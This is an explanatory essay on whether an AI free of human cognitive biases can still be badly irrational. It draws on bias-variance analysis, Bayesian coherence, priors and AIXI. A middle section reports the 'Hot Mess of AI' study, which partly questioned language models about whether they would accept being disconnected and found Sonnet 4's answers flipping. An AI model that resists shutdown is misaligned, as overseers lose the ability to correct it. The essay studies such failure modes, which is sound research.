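# Can an AI have fewer cognitive biases than people and still be badly irrational? How much rationality general intelligence needs

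## The question and the terms it uses

Cognitive biases are systematic errors in human judgement and choice. Psychologists have identified many since the 1970s, including anchoring, where an estimate moves towards a number the person has just seen; framing effects, where a choice changes with the wording of the options; and loss aversion, where a loss matters more to someone than a gain of the same size. Psychologists found these biases in experiments on people, and a mind with a different origin would not necessarily have them. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI), including Kaj Sotala, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, have expected designed minds to be more rational than human ones.

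This raises two questions. The first is whether an agent, meaning anything that takes in information and acts on it, could be free of every bias on the human list and still be badly irrational. If so, a machine could pass every test for those biases and still make ruinous mistakes. The second is how much rationality an agent needs, at minimum, to solve many different kinds of problems. This minimum matters to anyone who wants to infer good judgement from high ability, because the inference works only if the ability requires the judgement.

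Most current evidence on machines comes from language models, which are neural networks (programs made of very many adjustable numbers) that produce text. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which is called pretraining. They then train it further on chosen examples or on feedback about its answers, which is called fine-tuning. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's international expert report, recent improvements come increasingly from fine-tuning. One product of fine-tuning is the reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

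### Bias

A founding article of the field, Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), traced biases to heuristics, rules of thumb that work most of the time. For example, people judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it, which is a fair guide because distant objects look hazier. But this rule makes them overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them in very clear air, so the direction of the error is predictable from the weather.

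Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in judgements of probability. Their subjects read short personality sketches of people from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the chance that each sketch described an engineer. Some subjects had heard that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a belief given evidence, requires the odds in favour of "engineer" to be (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times higher for the subjects who had heard of 70 engineers. Both sets of subjects gave nearly the same answers, because they judged by how closely the sketch matched their picture of an engineer and ignored the make-up of the group. They correctly answered 0.7 or 0.3 when they had no sketch, but when a sketch contained nothing relevant to either profession, they answered 0.5 whichever proportion they had heard.

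A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated norm, in a predictable direction. In the engineer experiment, the norm is Bayes' rule. Unsystematic variation in an agent's answers to the same problem is noise. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a similar account in his book on bias. The review *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews relays his example of a basketball referee who makes many mistakes but has no bias, because when two players collide in a certain way, the referee picks at random which one to call for the foul.

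The reviewer thinks Kelly's account is too wide. Someone who always makes the same slip in long division, or always commits the same logical fallacy, departs from a norm in a patterned way, yet few people would call that person biased. This seems right about ordinary speech, but the wide sense is still more useful for machines, because their regular errors may be unlike anything people have a word for. The wide sense also allows for an agent that has none of the listed human biases but has others of its own.

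### Rationality in belief and in action

The essay *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* describes epistemic rationality as systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs. Its example of an inaccurate belief is that of someone who goes to get a book from a bookcase that does not exist. Accuracy is the aim, but whether a belief fits the evidence is a better test of the believer. A traveller who glances at a stopped station clock, with no reason to suspect it, forms a false belief in a sensible way. If she then notices that the hands have not moved for ten minutes and still trusts them, her belief no longer fits her evidence, even if the clock happens to show the right time. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes the same point about people who long ago believed that the sun goes round the earth, which was false but supported by the evidence they had.

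Instrumental rationality means choosing what serves one's goals, given one's beliefs. If the traveller wants above all to catch the 9.10, believes that it is 9.08, and orders another coffee, she fails by this standard whether or not the clock is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* mentions that some people take decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, to be a theory of instrumental rationality.

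The encyclopedia article *Rationality* points out that in ordinary speech, being reasonable usually includes having sensible goals, which a purely instrumental account does not require. There is good reason to drop this requirement for machines, because a designed agent may have goals that no person would choose, and whether it pursues them well is a separate question from whether anyone should have given it those goals.

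### General intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and looked for what they had in common. The result was an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an environment can be any situation, task or problem. One of their everyday examples is a cat that has learnt to hide at the first mention of the word "vet". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

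$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment in E, the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and that have a limited total reward. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula is a definition, and a practical test still has to be designed.

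Under Legg and Hutter's definition, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it plays one complicated game superbly but can do nothing else. A crude learning program scores higher because it picks up simple regularities nearly anywhere, though it is poor at almost everything. This program keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still discusses Legg and Hutter's definition among the main candidates for a universal definition, along with a later one by Pei Wang that stresses adapting to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources.

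### What makes irrationality bad

One long-standing way to identify irrationality is to look for states of mind that clash. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* gives the example of a person who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. These beliefs cannot all be true, but the clash does him almost no harm, and we would learn little about how well he gets through life by counting such clashes.

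An agent is badly irrational when its avoidable loss is large, meaning that it ends up much less accurate, or achieves much less of its goals, than its evidence and resources allow. This loss is the difference between the expected result of the best procedure available to the agent and that of the procedure it actually uses. Both expectations rest on the evidence the agent has or could reasonably have gathered, and the agent's own goals determine how good each result is.

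Avoidable loss excludes bad luck, ignorance that no reasonable precaution would have cured, and peculiar goals. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI, a man on the Champs-Élysées sees an old friend across the road. There is no traffic nearby, so he starts to cross, and a cargo door that has fallen off a passing airliner crushes him. His avoidable loss is zero, because crossing was the best choice given what he knew. Someone who crosses a busy road without looking is also ignorant, in this case of the approaching truck, but that loss counts because they could have looked and the risk of not looking was too great. A third person might cross the avenue again and again, by the shortest safe route, because she wants to touch every lamp post on it. Her goal is peculiar, but she has lost nothing by her own measure.

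The reference to resources matters as much as the reference to evidence, because every person and machine would score close to zero when compared with a reasoner that had unlimited computing power, and such a standard could not distinguish a careful agent from a reckless one. An essay at Edge gives the example of a pedestrian in the path of a car. Deciding to pull him clear is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. Herbert Simon had made the general case in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted a standard compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have.

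If "what the agent could have done" means what it could have done with exactly the program it was running, then no agent ever loses anything avoidable, since every program does what it does. Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* by holding the hardware fixed and letting the program vary. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program that does best on its hardware in its environment, so a bad program on a good machine counts as a loss. In practice nobody knows the best program for a brain or a large neural network, so any estimate of avoidable loss has to rest on some better procedure that the agent is known to be capable of, such as looking before crossing.

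Whether a language model is irrational depends on the goal it is judged against. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, observe that developers train these models to predict text and then judge the output as they would judge a person's reasoning. A model that repeats a common human fallacy may be predicting human text very well. It is irrational only relative to some other goal, such as giving the user a correct answer. That is usually the sensible goal to assume, because people consult the model for correct answers, but a claim that a model is irrational means little unless it specifies the goal.

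### Three thresholds

The phrase "minimum rationality" can refer to three different thresholds, which are easy to confuse. The belief threshold is the rationality a creature needs to have beliefs and desires at all. Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1981) sets this threshold far below ideal rationality, and some philosophers deny that it exists. The problem-solving threshold is the rationality an agent needs to achieve goals across many kinds of environment. The human threshold is the level at which an agent's avoidable losses are no greater than those of people at the same tasks.

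These thresholds do not have to be passed in a fixed order. The crude learning program with its table already has a trace of general problem-solving ability, but few people would say it has beliefs. Legg and Hutter accept this, because they do not care how an agent works internally if it performs well in a wide range of environments. A far better successor might therefore pass the problem-solving threshold while philosophers still disagreed about whether it had beliefs. Conversely, a person with a severe delusion has beliefs but may be unable to run a household.

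People pass both the belief threshold and the problem-solving threshold, so the human level of rationality is evidently enough for a mind built like a human one. Less might also be enough. A mind built differently might need more, because it might lack the habits and institutions that catch many human errors before they do harm. An agent could also match people in total loss but have a quite different bias profile, which is the pattern of strengths and directions across its biases.

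### How much the definition of intelligence decides

Legg and Hutter's definition of general intelligence already requires some instrumental rationality. An agent whose actions bore no relation to its goals would do about as well as one that acted at random, and random action scores near the bottom of their scale. Because this follows from the definition, no experiment could show otherwise. AI researchers often go further and treat intelligence and rationality as the same thing. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) describes how they use rationality as a stand-in for intelligence, for lack of a workable definition, and how many of them equate rationality with maximising utility, a numerical score for how well an outcome serves the agent. The paper objects that equating the two would make it impossible to act rationally but unethically. This objection has some force against utility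 maximisation as an account of reason as a whole, but much less against the modest claim that an agent which reliably achieves its goals must be choosing its means reasonably well.

But an agent could fail disastrously in one complicated environment, perhaps the one its users care about, with no visible effect on its score. The formula adds up performance over all environments, and an environment whose shortest description is twenty bits longer than another's gets about a millionth of the weight. These weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in decisions but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, as a basis for the weights.

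Accounting for resources widens the gap between intelligence and rationality. Legg and Hutter leave resources out of their definition, arguing that a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. Their scale measures what an agent achieves, whereas avoidable loss measures how far it falls short of what it could have achieved. Two machines might earn the same high score, one by using modest hardware well and the other by wasting most of an enormous computer. The second would be generally intelligent but, relative to its resources, badly irrational. Other definitions rule out such a machine. Ray Kurzweil's, which Legg and Hutter quote, makes intelligence the ability to use limited resources optimally in achieving goals, so a highly intelligent agent with large avoidable losses would be a contradiction in terms.

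If intelligence instead means reasoning ability, an agent can have it and fail to use it. Legg and Hutter also discuss a statement, signed by 52 experts, that describes intelligence as a "very general mental capability" involving reasoning, planning and abstract thought. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that the psychologist Keith Stanovich and his colleagues regard rationality as broader than what the usual intelligence tests measure, and that Stanovich has proposed a separate test for it. Under this definition, a person or a machine might reason very well when set a problem but seldom do so when deciding how to act. Evidence is needed to determine how often that happens and how far it can go.

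## Why fewer biases need not mean fewer errors

### Bias and variance

Suppose an agent estimates a quantity whose true value is t. Its answer, X, may change from one attempt to the next, and m is the average of its answers over many attempts. Mean squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, is the average of the squared gap between answer and truth. It splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-t)^2]=(m-t)^2+\mathbb{E}[(X-m)^2]$$

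The term (m − t)² is the squared bias, which measures how far the average answer is from the truth. The other term is the variance, which measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. The formula follows from writing X − t as (X − m) + (m − t), squaring it and taking the average. The cross term, 2(X − m)(m − t), averages to zero because the answers' deviations above and below their average cancel.

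Suppose two agents estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. The first always answers 90, so it has a bias of −10, no variance and a mean squared error of 100. The second agent's answers average exactly 100, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20. It has no bias, but its mean squared error is 400, four times the first agent's. Much of that error may be avoidable, since an agent with time to average four independent estimates would reduce it to 100.

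The comparison assumes that squared error is a fair measure of the harm. If an answer is useful only when it falls within 5 of the truth, the agent that always says 90 fails every time. The scattered agent succeeds about one time in five, assuming its answers follow a bell curve. Variance is therefore not always worse than bias, but under most measures a large enough variance does more harm than a modest bias.

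*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, uses a shooting range to explain the difference between bias and noise. One team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the rifle's sight is bent. Another team's shots scatter widely around the bull's-eye. Someone who sees only the backs of the targets can't tell the biased team from an accurate one, but can still see the scatter. Similarly, an investigator can measure noise without knowing the right answer.

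Some of their examples concern disagreement between people. Among judges randomly assigned asylum cases, one admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Other examples concern a single person's inconsistency, which is the kind of noise that matters for judging one agent. When software developers estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71% on average. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that he suspected noise was often a worse source of error than bias. He thought people overlook noise because it shows up only in the statistics of many decisions, whereas they can recognise a bias in a single decision and point to its cause.

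Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, add information as a third component of accuracy and illustrate all three with a game. Someone flips a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads, which is 0.25. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 0.36 in every round. Another knows the coin is fair, but she hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first flip. She says 0.5 after hearing "heads" and 0 after hearing "tails". Her forecasts average 0.25, so she has no bias. Yet her expected squared error is about 0.063 higher than that of someone who always says 0.25, while the biased forecaster's is only about 0.012 higher.

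In the same game, an agent can go wrong with no noise and no bias on average. A forecaster who sees the real first flip but ignores it and keeps saying 0.25 has an expected squared error of 0.1875. Using the flip would have cut that to 0.125.

Satopää and colleagues applied their model to a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The organisers had improved forecasts by training people in probabilistic reasoning, putting them in teams, and picking out the most talented. In all three cases, noise reduction contributed most to the improvement, even though the training was meant to remove biases. The model assigns a single level of bias to each group of forecasters, so biases that differ between individuals may be counted as noise. Still, the result suggests that an effort to correct biases can succeed mostly by making people more consistent.

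### What a count of biases leaves out

The number of human biases an agent has is a poor measure of its irrationality, partly because the count ignores random error, or noise. But it is a poor measure even of systematic error.

Psychologists found the known cognitive biases by designing experiments around mistakes that people seemed likely to make. They had no reason to test for mistakes that people never make, so the list of biases leaves those out. Wikipedia's list has run to 165 entries, but a program that trusted a document more when its file name was longer could pass a test for every one of them. A test that measured only errors in the human direction would also miss an agent that erred in the opposite direction.

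A count of biases also gives each one the same weight, however large the errors it causes. Suppose ten kinds of problem come up equally often. One agent has ten biases, each of which shifts its estimates by 1 on a different kind of problem, so its mean squared error is 1. Another agent has a single bias, which shifts its estimates by 20 on one kind of problem, so its mean squared error is 40. The second agent looks ten times more rational if we only count biases.

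Removing a bias can even make an agent worse off. McKay and Efferson discuss a machine that winnows grain by blowing the chaff away. Its operator does best with a fan speed that seldom blows away wheat but more often leaves chaff behind. A faster fan would make fewer mistakes overall, but it would lose more wheat, which costs more than leftover chaff. At the best speed, the machine's errors lean predictably towards leftover chaff, so a simple count of biases would include this one.

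Finally, irrelevant details may sway a machine in ways that they would not sway any person. The list of human biases includes some irrelevant influences, such as the wording of a choice, but GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, had a much stranger weakness. A short puzzle gives the number of brothers and sisters that a girl called Alice has, and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters. Changing only the numbers makes the puzzle no harder, but it made GPT-4's rate of correct answers swing widely, down to almost zero in the worst case. A person who understood one version would solve the others. Newer models are much stronger, but testing GPT-4 only for anchoring, framing and loss aversion would not have revealed this fault.

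### Error-incoherence in language models

Bias and variance are easier to separate in a language model than in a person, because a researcher can put the same question to the same model many times without the model remembering its earlier answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to study how AI systems fail. They wanted to know whether very capable systems are more likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently or to act in ways that serve no goal at all. The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The team defined error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance:

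$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. These were current in the summer of 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU). In SWE-Bench, the models fixed bugs in real software, and automatic tests checked the fixes. The team also asked the models about their own inclinations, such as whether they would accept being disconnected.

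Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the sample questions shown before each one, which should not affect the answer. The models changed their answer at least once on a large share of the GPQA questions. In one of the most extreme cases, a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt.

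Across all the tasks, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, the team compared the shorter half of a model's attempts at each question with the longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one. Deliberately giving a model a larger reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

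On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks, of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger networks got closer to the target, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

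Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the total error falls. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. Accuracy improved fastest with size on the hardest questions, where error-incoherence tended to rise. A single software test shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a model's code passes the test in a fraction p of its attempts, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. The total error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is p. If the model improves from passing 20% of the time to 90%, its error falls from 0.8 to 0.1 while its error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.9.

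The relation is looser over many tests, because a test that the model always fails adds only bias and one that it always passes adds nothing. This arithmetic doesn't explain away the finding about length, because on SWE-Bench total error generally rose along with error-incoherence as the models took more actions.

### Criticism of the study

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected to the word "incoherence", which the team had originally used on its own. A model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth would count as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever went wrong, and a broken program that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thought the results on model size tended to go against the paper's emphasis. In Gemma 3, another family of models the team tested, error-incoherence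 on one set of questions fell with size in four of the five difficulty groups and rose slightly only in the hardest. RobertM's most serious complaint was that the experiments did not justify conclusions about the ways far more capable systems would fail.

One reader added that behaving randomly is sometimes best. A good player of rock, paper, scissors varies her moves unpredictably, and would score badly on a measure of variance. The objection is weaker against these experiments, because Hägele and colleagues mostly used tasks with a definite right answer, but it limits how far the measure can be extended to open-ended work.

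Members of the team replied in the comments on the post. They agreed that the word had caused confusion, and one of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. They also accepted that the blog post announcing the research had been sloppy in places, and revised it. In the new version, Hägele and colleagues write that they care mainly about what a model's errors look like, "rather than how frequently they occur". They stood by the paper's main findings, above all the link between length and error-incoherence. On size, they defended only the claim that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less incoherent. The data support that modest claim, but they are much weaker evidence of how a system far beyond the tested models would fail.

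*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the link between longer reasoning and less repeatable answers. It argues that a long chain of reasoning can probably make more answer options look plausible than a short one can, whichever model is used. If so, the correlation is real but comes from the questions and reveals little about the models. Comparing short and long attempts at the same question does not rule this out. Either way, the practical warning for someone who relies on a model's answers is that those reached through unusually long reasoning are less likely to be repeatable.

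### If every systematic error is a bias

An obvious objection to the argument against counting biases is that it works only because the list of human biases is too short. If a bias is any systematic departure from a norm, then a program that relies on long file names is biased, and so is a model that fails a puzzle whenever the puzzle contains certain numbers. An agent with no biases of any kind would make neither mistake.

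This is correct, and it means that an irrational agent can no longer count as unbiased just because nobody has listed its biases. But the wide definition still doesn't count noise. The agent whose answers average 100 with a standard deviation of 20 has no bias under that definition, yet its mean squared error is four times that of the agent that always says 90. Even under the wide definition, a count of biases also ignores how much harm each one does, so an agent with only one bias may still make disastrous errors.

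The objector might go further and argue that noise is really bias that nobody has yet explained. This is partly right, because whether an error counts as bias or noise depends on what we hold fixed. *Noisy Decisions* (2021) gives the example of reviewers of proposals for conference talks, one of whom may be generous to proposals on a particular topic, while another is keen on new ideas and harsh on familiar ones. Across a panel these leanings look like scatter, but each is a regular tendency of one reviewer. Similarly, the forecaster who ignored the first coin flip was right on average over the whole game, but he was 0.25 too low whenever that flip was heads and 0.25 too high whenever it was tails.

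Some of the variance in language models' errors may have a predictable cause too. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that many apparently random failures happen because a model loses track of something it read much earlier in a long task. The post proposes testing this by repeating the information just before the model has to decide, to see whether the failure goes away. It reports no such test, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

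Taken to its limit, though, this argument makes the word "bias" useless. A language model's answers vary partly because it draws random numbers. In principle, the same text and the same random numbers will produce the same answer, so every mistake repeats if enough is held fixed. All variance then counts as bias, and "free of bias" means "free of error". An unbiased agent could not make irrational judgements, but only because of how the objector defined "bias", and nobody could show that an agent was unbiased without checking all its possible answers.

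A better definition counts an error as a bias only if its direction can be predicted from some feature of the situation that an observer could describe in advance. That feature could be the length of a file name or the result of the first coin flip, but not the random numbers inside a language model. By this definition, an agent with no human biases may have other, worse ones. An agent with few biases of any kind may still be badly irrational because one of them does great harm or because its answers are very noisy.

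Noise is the easiest of these faults to find, because asking the same question repeatedly will reveal it even when nobody knows the right answer. An unfamiliar bias may not make the repeated answers differ at all. To find it, someone needs questions with known answers and has to think of varying the feature that causes the error.

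## How an agent can be perfectly consistent and still believe absurd things

Researchers can look for irrationality without a list of biases by checking whether an agent's beliefs are consistent with each other. This check doesn't require questions with known answers, and it works for any kind of mind. But an agent with perfectly consistent beliefs can still learn nothing from experience.

### Coherence and the Dutch book

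An agent's degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities, are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. The axioms require that no probability is below zero, that a logical truth has probability 1, and that the probability that one or the other of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Bayesians, who treat learning as revising probabilities, add a rule called conditionalization. When evidence arrives, the agent drops every possibility it rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor so that they again add up to 1.

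The best-known argument for coherence goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an agent whose probability for a claim A is 0.75 and whose probability for "not A" is 0.30. These add up to 1.05 instead of 1. The agent will therefore pay 75 dollars for a ticket that returns 100 if A is true, and 30 dollars for a ticket that returns 100 if A is false. Someone who sells it both tickets can't lose:

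| Agent's gain or loss, in dollars | A is true | A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on A, price 75 | +25 | −75 |
| Ticket on "not A", price 30 | −30 | +70 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

Coherence removes this danger. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss if the prices obey the axioms (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dutch Book Arguments*).

The argument has gaps, even leaving aside whether the threat of exploitation would make a real agent coherent. An incoherent agent might refuse to bet, or it might profit by selling both tickets at its own prices, collecting 105 dollars and paying out 100. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objects that the argument depends on connecting beliefs to preferences, and that this connection may have little to do with whether the beliefs are any good.

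Another argument for coherence doesn't involve bets. If the agent changes its probabilities for A and not-A from 0.75 and 0.30 to 0.725 and 0.275, they add up to 1, and its total squared error falls whether A is true or false. The error falls from 0.1525 to 0.15125 if A is true, and from 1.0525 to 1.05125 if A is false.

Yet coherence may demand too much of an agent that knows its own reasoning can fail. In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, Christensen (2007) imagines proving a theorem of logic and then hearing that a friend has been putting a drug in people's coffee that causes reasoning errors in 99% of them without their noticing. If the theorem is true, coherence requires complete confidence in it, because it is a logical truth. Christensen thinks such confidence would be irrational even for someone who happened to be immune to the drug, so a slightly incoherent agent can be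 more reasonable than a coherent one. A simple example with a coin shows that a perfectly coherent agent can also be far less reasonable than an ordinary person.

### A thousand heads

The axioms govern how an agent's beliefs fit together, and conditionalization governs how they change. Neither determines the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence.

An agent is about to watch 1,001 flips of an unfamiliar coin. There are 2¹⁰⁰¹ possible sequences of heads and tails, and the agent gives each the same probability. This assignment seems fair and is coherent. The first 1,000 flips all land heads. Conditionalization eliminates every sequence except two, one ending in heads and the other in tails. These two began with equal probabilities, and scaling both up by the same factor keeps them equal. The agent therefore gives the next flip a 1/2 probability of landing heads,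 just as it would have after 1,000 tails.

Another agent assumes that the coin has some fixed chance p of landing heads, and treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Its probability for n heads in a row is the average of pⁿ over those values, which is 1/(n + 1). Its probability for one more head is then:

$$P(\text{head}\mid n\text{ heads})=\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,n+1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,n}\,dp}=\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

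This is Laplace's rule of succession, and after 1,000 heads it gives 1001/1002, or about 0.999.

Both agents are coherent and revise their beliefs by the same rule. Suppose the coin has a head on each side. The equal-sequence agent has a squared error of 0.25 on every flip, which adds up to 250 over the first 1,000. The Laplace agent's errors shrink so quickly that their total never reaches 0.65, however many times the coin is flipped. The equal-sequence agent would also sell, for 51 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the next flip lands heads. It would lose 49 cents every time and never raise its price. A tail was always logically possible, so none of these losses was guaranteed and this is not a Dutch book. But the agent could have avoided them, because it had all the evidence it needed and the better calculation is easy.

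Giving every sequence the same probability amounts to being certain that the coin is fair and that the flips do not influence each other, which is an extreme opinion even though it looks even-handed. It is a sensible working assumption, since most coins are very nearly fair, but a tiny doubt would have let the agent learn from the flips. Suppose it had given a probability of one in a million to a two-headed coin and the rest to a fair one. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the two-headed coin, so after 20 heads in a row the agent would think the two about equally likely. After 30 it would be about 99.9% sure that the coin had two heads.

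Tests for human biases about chance would not detect this fault, because the agent never commits the gambler's fallacy of thinking that a tail is "due" after a run of heads, and it never sees a pattern in random results.

An agent can commit the gambler's fallacy and still be as coherent as the other two agents. It might start out certain that the flips work like draws without replacement from a bag of 1,000 tickets marked "heads" and 1,000 marked "tails". After 999 heads in a row, only one of the 1,001 remaining tickets is marked "heads", so the agent gives the next head a probability of 1/1001.

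### Carnap's choice and Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed a slightly different form of the equal-sequence prior in *On Inductive Logic* (1945). He imagined 101 objects, each with or without a certain property, and gave equal weight to every complete description of them. Someone who uses this prior and sees that 100 of the objects have the property still gives a probability of 1/2 that the last one does. Carnap thought Ludwig Wittgenstein had proposed this way of measuring probability in the *Tractatus* without examining its consequences. Adopting it, Carnap wrote, would mean "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

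Carnap preferred to give equal weight to each possible number of objects with the property, then divide each weight equally among the arrangements that produce that number. With three coin flips, there can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 heads, so each number gets 1/4. The one sequence with three heads gets the whole 1/4, while the three sequences with two heads get 1/12 each. If the first two flips are heads, the odds on a third are 1/4 to 1/12, or 3 to 1. This is a probability of 3/4, the same as Laplace's rule gives.

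But Carnap also pointed out that Laplace's rule leads to contradictions if people apply it to every property. Suppose someone sorts pebbles into four kinds by whether they are black and whether they are round. Before anyone has looked at a pebble, the rule gives each kind a probability of 1/2, so the four probabilities add up to 2. Carnap's own formula avoids this. If s₁ of the s pebbles observed so far have a property, and the property covers w of the k basic kinds, the next pebble has it with probability (s₁ + w)/(s + k). Each of the four kinds then starts with a probability of 1/4.

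This formula needs a list of basic properties, and in the following decade the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much its predictions depend on that list. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we expect the pattern of green to continue, we will predict that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, but if we expect the pattern of grue to continue, we will predict that they will be blue.

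The same trick works with the coin. A flip is a "hail" if it is one of the first 1,000 and lands heads, or comes later and lands tails. All 1,000 flips so far have been hails, so Laplace's rule, applied to hails, gives a probability of 1001/1002 that the next flip will be a hail, which means it will land tails. An agent can coherently apply the rule to either heads or hails, but not to both.

"Hail" seems artificial because its definition mentions the number of the flip. Goodman argued that this kind of artificiality depends on which terms one starts with. People who had grown up with "hail" and its opposite would need to mention the number of the flip to define "heads". We favour "heads" because of an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well. This bias is very useful, but coherence doesn't provide it.

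### An ideal agent that stops exploring

The equal-sequence agent can't learn because it rules out a biased coin from the start. Giving every possibility some weight is a good remedy for an agent that only makes predictions, but an agent that also chooses actions may never collect the evidence that would correct its beliefs.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter described in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of such an agent. Its prior gives every environment a nonzero weight based on program length, as Legg and Hutter's intelligence scale does. It revises these weights by conditionalization as observations and rewards come in. At each step it chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all the environments by their current weights. No computer could run it exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward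 under AIXI's prior, although other agents may do better in particular environments.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so there are many versions of this prior. The choice of language matters little for pure prediction, because changing it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

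Their proof uses a "dogmatic" prior. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and we can pick any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as always pulling the left of two levers. Now imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. Leike and Hutter call this endless zero reward "hell". The dogmatic prior weights this environment against the normal mixture of environments in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number. As long as the agent obeys, both predict exactly the same observations, so no observation can change the ratio. If the agent disobeys, it gets nothing in the threatening environment and at most 1 in the normal mixture:

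$$\text{value of disobeying}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1\;<\;\varepsilon$$

The agent therefore obeys whenever it expects obedience to bring more than ε. If ε is 0.01 and the left lever reliably yields 0.02, the agent will keep pulling it forever, even if the right lever would yield 1 every time. Its predictions about the left lever become very accurate, and it is wrong only about the right lever, which it never tries. Similarly, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI guess only a third of the digits in a string of zeros and ones correctly, when random guessing would get half right.

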